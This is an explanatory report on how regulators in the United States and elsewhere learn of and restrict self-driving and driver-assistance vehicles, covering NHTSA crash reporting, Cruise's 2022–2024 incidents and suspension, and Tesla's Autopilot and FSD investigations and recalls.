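OMB asks each agency, on a standard form, how it has actually used the information it collects. In its 2026 answer, NHTSA says it uses crash reports to look for patterns that may indicate a defect, decide which crashes need follow-up, and judge whether manufacturers are meeting their legal duties, but it doesn't name any investigation or recall.

In its July 2026 notice, NHTSA says that its contacts with companies over the order contributed to the opening of seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. It doesn't list them, and some of the investigations it says the contacts "contributed" to may have begun for other reasons. It also doesn't say whether any of the recalls narrowed the conditions in which a vehicle could drive.

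Individual cases show how much the starting point can vary:

| Investigation | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare, October 2024 | Four crash reports under the order |
| Waymo collisions and traffic violations, May 2024 | Crash reports and publicly available accounts of other incidents |
| Tesla traffic violations, October 2025 | Owners' complaints, media coverage and crash reports |
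| Waymo and school buses, October 2025 | Media coverage of a video; a school district later supplied more cases |

The order works best when similar crashes keep happening and the companies know about them. One fatal crash in fog could have many causes, but four crashes in poor visibility suggest a common weakness that someone reading all the reports can spot. For traffic violations, NHTSA depends much more on witnesses and on whether anyone was filming.

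Interference with emergency vehicles presents the same difficulty. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi can block a fire engine without crashing, so crash reports filed under the order would reveal only a small part of such a pattern.

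Even a very informative crash report does not directly affect where a car may drive, because NHTSA does not issue operating permits that it could restrict. California issues such permits and can restrict them, which is one reason its decision to collect the same reports matters.

### Where the order stands in December 2026

The order runs until April 2028, but OMB last approved its data collection in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA began the renewal only in March 2026, when it asked for an "extension". By May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

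The gap in OMB approval could matter because companies do not have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB approval number. A company facing a penalty might try to use the gap as a defense. Reporting continued, and NHTSA's public files include data up to May 15, 2026. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

A permanent rule would make the order's reporting requirements more secure. NHTSA had promised a proposal for November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but was still drafting it at the end of July 2026. The law firm Sidley noted that the proposal might also expand the requirements. NHTSA rejected almost every change that commenters suggested in 2026, but said it would reconsider the 30-second window while writing the rule. The debates over mileage and Level 2 will probably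 resume then too.

NHTSA appears to have abandoned a more ambitious federal program. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the agency proposed the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies could have volunteered for closer federal oversight, including independent assessments and regular reporting, and the program would have offered a new route to exemptions from vehicle standards. Later that year, the law firm Sidley described its fate as "up in the air". NHTSA's July 2026 summary of its work on automated vehicles does not mention the program.

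Since June 2025, NHTSA's policy has allowed it to attach operating terms to the exemptions that some vehicles need from federal vehicle standards, such as those without a steering wheel, and to revise those terms later. A company might start with a small, low-speed service and get permission to expand as its system improves, or face new terms if safety problems arise. An exemption with such terms is much more like a state permit than a recall is. But the policy doesn't give NHTSA this control over a robotaxi that already meets the federal standards.

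### Reporting in Europe and Britain

In Europe and Britain, the authorities that receive safety reports can also act on a vehicle's approval. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they become aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cites this rule in support of its shorter window, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles and have no comparable approval to lose. Like the American order, the UN rule is weakened by its dependence on what the manufacturer knows. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety problems in service to the authorities. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to collect safety information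 from the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle, and to change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorization. In June 2026, the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe for a global regulation on ADS, whose draft covered safety cases and monitoring after deployment, according to NHTSA. The vote does not itself change American law, so NHTSA would still have to write any such duties into its own rules.

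## Cruise, 2022 to 2024

On June 2, 2022, Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and by January 2025 it had ceased operations. In between, incidents led to limits on its cars three times. Cruise imposed the first limits itself and agreed to the second at the California DMV's request. The third time, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### The left-turn crash

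On June 3, 2022, the day after Cruise got its permission, one of its driverless cars began an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic with no green arrow). Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the car braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other vehicle instead went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

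The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise nevertheless disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced its ODD to a smaller area, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). It installed new software on July 6 and then gradually brought the turns back.

The recall came last, on August 26, when Cruise filed it for 80 driving systems that already had the new software. NHTSA had suggested the filing as a way to inform the public, so the recall disclosed a restriction that was already in place.

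Cruise pointed out that this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Turns are the right measure of exposure here, but a single crash gives only a very rough rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash in 22,000 turns to one in nearly 5 million. Cruise would have needed roughly 370,000 turns without another such crash to show from road experience alone that the new software had a lower rate than one in 123,560.

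Cruise relied on its finding that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the left-turn crash. This is a reasonable check on a known failure, but it can't show how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the company's federal crash reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation into hard braking by Cruise cars in December 2022. It concerned rear-end collisions, a different problem from the left-turn crash, although hard braking played a part in both.

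### Blocked streets and a larger service

That same month, Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. San Francisco objected. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 separate unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles, most of them Cruise's. The city also described Cruise cars blocking buses and light-rail vehicles, obstructing a fire vehicle on its way to an emergency, running over a fire hose and entering an emergency scene, according to the commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023).

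Some of the stops reported to the city lasted for hours. Its transportation authority thought the 911 calls captured only a fraction of the problem, since most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, as the California State Assembly briefing recounts. A car that stalls at 2 a.m. also delays far fewer people than one that stalls in front of a full bus at rush hour. The city therefore wanted the Commission to

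- keep paid driverless service out of downtown and out of peak hours,
- let the fleet grow only in set steps, and
- make performance data public for at least 30 days before any expansion.

The Commission's staff treated the city's objections as a comment rather than a valid protest, because under the Commission's rules a protest can't reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. They assessed whether Cruise's application was complete and its passenger safety plan reasonable. Cruise repeated its argument that its cars' performance was a matter for the DMV, and said that enforcing traffic rules was up to the city. It also had 39 letters of support, including some from organizations of blind people and wheelchair users who expected driverless cars to make travel easier.

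The Commission approved the expansion in August 2023. Cruise was already allowed to give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time. The decision let it charge for rides throughout the city, which presumably gave it a good reason to send out more cars.

Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. Late on August 17, one collided with a fire engine, and an ambulance took the Cruise passenger to the hospital with what the company called "non-severe injuries". Tech Brew (2023) reported that Cruise said buildings at the intersection had blocked the car's view around the corner, among other complicating factors.

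The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) called this an order, but the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* used the word "requested". Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while the DMV investigated. At the time, the department's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it depended on Cruise's cooperation for anything milder.

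Halving the fleet should have roughly halved the number of times a Cruise car encountered a fire engine, but it did not make each encounter safer. The cars could also still operate in the same area and during the same hours, even though the city's complaints were largely about busy streets and times. By October, Cruise and the DMV were discussing Cruise's plans to increase its fleet again.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

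At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash and released the results with an outside legal review (Cruise, 2024). The times below are approximate and start when the Cruise car hit the woman.

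| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.8 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise software starts to brake and steer |
| Impact | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 seconds after | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward |
| 5.8 seconds after | The system detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and starts an immediate stop |
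| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But the car then drove on, dragging her. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

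The software was supposed to choose its response according to the type of collision. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg. The software misjudged her position and classified the crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not recognize it as an acceptable place to stop.

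The software never recognized that a person was under the car. The car made its final stop because of the wheel mismatch, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

### What officials knew

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that after the collision the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials that day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which conducted the legal review. Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

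The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the department saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's employees maintained that they had shown the complete video. Quinn Emanuel found that they had played it or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. A forensic check could not establish which video had been on the screen.

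This dispute matters less because nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received a copy of the full video on October 13.

Cruise met San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon. This time the video played properly, and the officials asked to see it again as many as half a dozen times. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The city officials had no power over the permit, but they got a clearer account than the department that controlled it.

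Like its briefing to the DMV, Cruise's early written crash reports to federal regulators were incomplete. The Standing General Order required the company to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's reports of October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging, which first appeared in an update on November 3. The two early reports described only a collision that another driver had started, although NHTSA had received the full video on October 3.

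Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. The company had left the federal crash reports mainly to a paralegal. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, but concluded that this did not establish an intent to mislead.

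That conclusion needs some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the review covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's.

### Suspension and recall

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It gave two main reasons for suspending the commercial permit:

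- Judging by their performance, Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public's operation. By moving again with the woman underneath, the car had increased the risk of further injury.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose that movement. The DMV wrote that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles.

The department applied separate rules on unreasonable and immediate risks to the public to the testing permit, but relied on the same facts. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). To get its permits back, it would have to explain the cause of the crash and why it had not shared the complete footage at the start, and show that it had tested its changes. The order was a suspension with no set end date, although the Assembly briefing calls it a revocation.

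In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney welcomed the suspension and again called on the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city where it operated. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2, 2023) gives several reasons, including the DMV's decision and a wish to regain public trust. Another was Cruise's new estimate that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

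Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance is about 5% at the better end of its estimate and only about 39% at the worse end. A clean record before October 2 would therefore have been poor evidence that the software was safe in this situation.

The recall covered 950 driving systems. Cruise had written a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on October 2, and it promised to install the update before resuming driverless service. Cruise never resumed that service, so there is no driverless road record to show whether the update worked.

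### The return with safety drivers

On May 14, 2024, Cruise restarted autonomous driving with human supervision, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). The report, filed in August, covered 1,194 vehicles and dealt with unexpected braking, which NHTSA had begun investigating 20 months earlier. The recall applied to software from before the May restart, so, like the 2022 recall, it took no cars off the road.

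Cruise spent much of that year settling with the authorities.

| Authority | Date | Payment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report in a federal investigation |

The CPUC charged its maximum of $7,500 a day, Claims Journal (2024) reported. In its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted to providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This admission is hard to reconcile with the finding of Cruise's own lawyers ten months earlier. The lawyers had relied heavily on employees' attempts to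 play the full video, whereas the criminal charge concerned the written report.

Under its settlement with Cruise, NHTSA could have seen in unusual detail how a company sets its own operating conditions. For at least two years, Cruise would have had to report its miles and vehicles by zip code, its software updates and its known traffic violations. It would also have had to state the safety benchmarks it needed to meet before expanding and the results that would make it cut back. NHTSA did not set those thresholds, but it could have seen whether Cruise kept to them.

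The arrangement had little time to work because GM stopped funding Cruise in late 2024. When NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation on January 14, 2025, it noted that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of the company's driving systems remained on public roads.

### The crash or the cover-up

One explanation for Cruise's end is that its crashes showed its cars were unsafe. The DMV listed the car's performance as a separate ground for suspension, and two years earlier it had withdrawn Pony.ai's permit over a crash that apparently involved no dispute about disclosure. NHTSA had opened its pedestrian investigation on October 16, eight days before the suspension. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes the investigation to two federal crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

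The other explanation is that Cruise lost its permits because it withheld information. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, and officials grew angrier during that time. At a meeting on October 16, one official told Cruise that it had misled the department. All three settlements, which totaled a little over $2.1 million, were for poor disclosure, not for how the car drove. After the fire-engine crash in August, which led to no dispute over disclosure, the DMV had accepted a smaller fleet instead of suspending Cruise's permits.

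The dragging alone could probably have justified a suspension, as the Pony.ai case suggests. But a regulator choosing between a suspension and a negotiated limit also has to decide whether it can trust the company to describe its own failures. By late October, the DMV had good reason not to trust Cruise. The missing information probably made the suspension more likely and reinstatement harder.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the company's closure. The DMV had left Cruise a way to have its permits reinstated, and Cruise had a software remedy for the defect, but GM decided to stop funding the service. If GM had continued, the suspension might have ended as Pony.ai's did, with a return under tighter conditions.

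### What remained in California law

San Francisco's complaints had more lasting effects than Cruise's recalls. In 2024, the state legislature passed AB 1777 in response to concerns from the city's public safety officials. Several of its provisions match problems the city had described:

- For cars that enter emergency scenes, officials can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles, known as emergency geofencing.
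- For cars that stop in the way, the company must run a dedicated emergency phone line, certain vehicles must have two-way voice communication, and emergency officials must be able to move the car or have it moved.
- For traffic violations, police can issue the company a notice of noncompliance.

The DMV put these requirements into its rules of April 2026. A company whose cars violate a geofence can face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The same rules gave the department the power to impose partial restrictions, which it lacked when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet. They also let it act against an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", wording that closely fits the dragging.

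Emergency geofencing temporarily removes an area from a company's ODD, and, unusually, the people at the scene choose the area. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, but a car caught in traffic could take longer to get out, and someone would still have to move a stalled one. A geofence probably would not have prevented the August 2023 collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, because the engine was still on its way to a call.

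## Tesla: limits left to the driver

Cruise needed a permit for its driverless cars and decided where each one went. A carmaker needs no such permit for Level 2 driver assistance, and the driver decides when to switch it on. The owner's manual may restrict a feature to freeways even though the car lets the driver use it on a country road with crossings. The ODD is then partly advice, and the driver's attention has to make up for the limit that the car doesn't enforce.

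Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented example. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

### The 2016 crash in Florida

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a semitrailer on a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The highway was divided but had occasional intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot in those conditions. The software still allowed automated steering at up to 90 mph, BloombergNEF reported. The driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes the system was on, according to the broadcaster KQED.

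The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order them. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists two that it made to carmakers after the Williston crash:

- build in a safeguard so that drivers cannot use a Level 2 system outside the conditions it is meant for (recommendation H-17-41), and
- develop an effective way of monitoring whether the driver is engaged (H-17-42).

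The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said carmakers should be able to build the first safeguard with GPS maps. Tesla replied that it would consider the recommendations as its technology evolved, and that Autopilot improved safety overall.

After the crash, Tesla changed Autopilot to warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, with the timing based partly on the road, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. So the software could already take the road into account, but Tesla did not use this ability to stop Autosteer from working on unsuitable roads.

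The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in such safeguards. It repeated the recommendation, which was still outstanding when NHTSA (2020) sent the board an update.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its own Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. They studied video, data recorders and vehicle logs in depth for 446 crashes between 2018 and August 2022. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports over the following year, and for these the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results.

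| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None |
| The driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | None |
| An early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
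| Not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | None |

NHTSA focused on the first three groups, which make up about half of the total. It set aside 377 crashes because they were another driver's fault, unrelated, or impossible to judge, so a raw count of alleged Autopilot crashes would have greatly overstated the problem.

The frontal crashes were the deadliest, with 14 deaths and at least 49 injuries. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged,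 so the monitoring was not detecting inattention.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operating conditions. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to trust the system too much.

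One of the fatal crashes, in July 2023, closely resembled the one near Williston. A Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Tesla intended basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but seven years after the Williston crash, a driver could still use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic.

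### The recall of two million cars

In the autumn of 2023, NHTSA gave Tesla its tentative conclusions and said it expected a recall. On December 12, Tesla filed one for 2,031,220 cars, almost every Tesla with Autosteer in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. The report describes the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer.

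The remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. Some of the new checks applied outside controlled-access highways and near traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

The remedy restricted certain drivers but did not bar Autosteer from any road, even though its extra checks required the car to identify the type of road it was on. Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, states that neither the recall nor the remedy disables the feature. An attentive driver could still use Autosteer where Tesla had not intended it.

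A reasonable argument for this approach is that emergency vehicles also stop on freeways, where Tesla meant Autosteer to work, and a map-based limit would not help an inattentive driver there. But a limit would have kept Autosteer off the roads near Williston and Warrenton, however inattentive the driver was. The NTSB had asked for both measures, and Tesla adopted a version of only one.

Tesla's update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those in the recall, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is harder to determine whether the update worked.

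On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a new one into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries, and worrying results from early tests of updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it, which makes the drivers who most need that part the least likely to use it.

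The 20 crashes don't show whether the remedy worked. In the year before September 2023, NHTSA had placed 216 crashes in its three main groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month. The two rates are hard to compare because the cars received the update gradually, reports can arrive late, and NHTSA had not yet reviewed the later crashes as thoroughly. NHTSA also gave no mileage for either period. It does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

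### Full Self-Driving and the first recalls

Tesla's more extensive driver assistance system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also steers on city streets and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. It is still a Level 2 system. Tesla had specified the type of road Autopilot was meant for, and the car could have enforced that limit. FSD has far fewer such limits.

An early version of FSD Beta could roll slowly through some all-way stops if the owner chose this setting. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* lists the conditions: the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby. Tesla disabled the function in a recall. The recall changed the cars' behavior, but they could still drive through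 the same intersections. The old function shows that Tesla could tie a feature to detailed road conditions.

NHTSA asked for another recall in January 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), filed that February, covers 362,758 cars and four behaviors:

- driving through some intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for a while,
- not stopping for long enough at some stop signs,
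- adjusting speed poorly where the limit changed, and
- leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight.

Tesla again disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and said it knew of no related injuries or deaths. It changed the software but did not restrict where drivers could use it. At yellow lights, for example, the new software weighed how hard the car would have to brake against how far it would get before the light turned red, according to Tesla's description of the update, *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall*.

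### Fog, glare and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in poor visibility after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in which glare or something in the air impaired the cameras' view, and the system either did not detect this or warned the driver only just before the crash. In similar crashes in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

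In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until June 27, 2024. Tesla started work on an update to this software the next day, so the crash report may well have prompted it.

By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, so it is a weak remedy for this set even if it works as intended. NHTSA also suspected that it did not know of every case, because limitations in Tesla's data had kept the company from identifying crashes consistently.

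In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions make FSD hand control back to the driver, and how quickly. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A less noticeable warning makes it harder for drivers to recognize when conditions are unsuitable.

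NHTSA also wants Tesla to explain its advertising. In one post, Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". In another, it claimed that FSD could drive in a whiteout. When asked whether a driver could text while using one version of FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". These statements imply that conditions hardly matter and that drivers needn't pay full attention, even though their attention is the main safeguard.

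Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. The agency has defined the possible defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. A recall could therefore bring better detection and louder alerts, as the Autopilot recall did, and still let drivers use FSD in fog.

Tesla owners can use "Actually Smart Summon" to move their cars short distances in parking areas or on private property with a phone app. NHTSA received reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed its investigation in April 2026 after Tesla updated the software (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The feature made mistakes, but at low speeds they mostly caused minor damage.

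### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA returned to traffic violations in October 2025, two and a half years after the February 2023 recall. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opens an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic.

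Some of the incidents resembled a problem from the earlier recall. In 2023, Tesla had promised to improve how FSD moved out of turn-only lanes to continue straight. In 2025, NHTSA had complaints and crash reports of cars going straight through intersections from turn-only lanes. These incidents show that correcting four behaviors had not settled whether FSD obeyed traffic law more broadly. They don't prove that the first remedy failed, because the two behaviors aren't identical and millions more cars had FSD by then.

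Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The evidence came from drivers, police and the state transportation authority, so a similar fault might go unnoticed at an intersection with fewer witnesses.

NHTSA's main concern is whether a driver has time to intervene. Some cars reportedly came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove into the intersection, while others moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. A driver can be watching the road and still not expect either move, so better driver monitoring would do little to help.

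In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. It also requested monthly mileage with FSD on and off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) reports 62 owner complaints, up from 44 in October. Publicity about the investigation could explain some of the increase.

As of early December 2026, neither this investigation nor the one into poor visibility appears to have produced a recall.

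Serious crashes have continued. In September 2026, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Model Y turning left had killed a teacher in Batavia. Less than a week later, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Tesla's data listed driver assistance as engaged in both crashes. Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal filings that November.

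A record that the system was engaged does not show that it caused a crash. The driver of a Model 3 that hit a family's home in a fatal crash in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### The robotaxi service

Tesla also runs robotaxis and can set and enforce their operating conditions itself. It launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat. Apparent traffic violations drew NHTSA's attention within days, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

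On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so an observer inside could not take over in the usual way. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that Tesla planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. The company was also carrying passengers in Dallas by then.

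Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months. That total combines passenger service with testing. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph), while the two with reported injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a test driver. Without separate mileage for service and testing, the count is weak evidence of how safe the service is.

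Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have also crashed. In Dallas, one carrying two passengers drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and a passenger reported seeking medical care. These details come from The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces a federal crash report from September 2026.

Someone also petitioned NHTSA that month to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and supplied three links to video. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. One easily described operating restriction would keep the cars out of school zones during the hours when the lower limit applies. A software remedy would make them slow down instead. In October, NHTSA was still deciding whether to grant the petition.

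It is unclear whether any incident has changed where or when Tesla's robotaxis operate. NHTSA is examining whether the Cybercab complies with vehicle standards, not the conditions in which it may drive.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla advertises that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The main objection is that the figures for FSD and human drivers may include different types of crashes or driving.

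NHTSA noted in its Autopilot analysis that Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make a system no safer than a human driver look more than five times safer. Counting only airbag crashes in both groups would avoid this error, but Tesla can still miss severe crashes when a car has no cellular connection or the impact damages its antenna.

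A human supervises FSD during the miles that Tesla counts. A low crash rate may show that the driver and the system are safe together, but not how the system would perform alone, because drivers take over in some of the most dangerous moments. Drivers may also use FSD more on easier roads, which would lower its crash rate regardless of how well the software drives.

In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that called Tesla's statistics misleading and incomplete. The letter cited a Reuters investigation and warned that Tesla's claims could affect how drivers use FSD. An owner who believes FSD is much safer than a human driver has less reason to watch the road.

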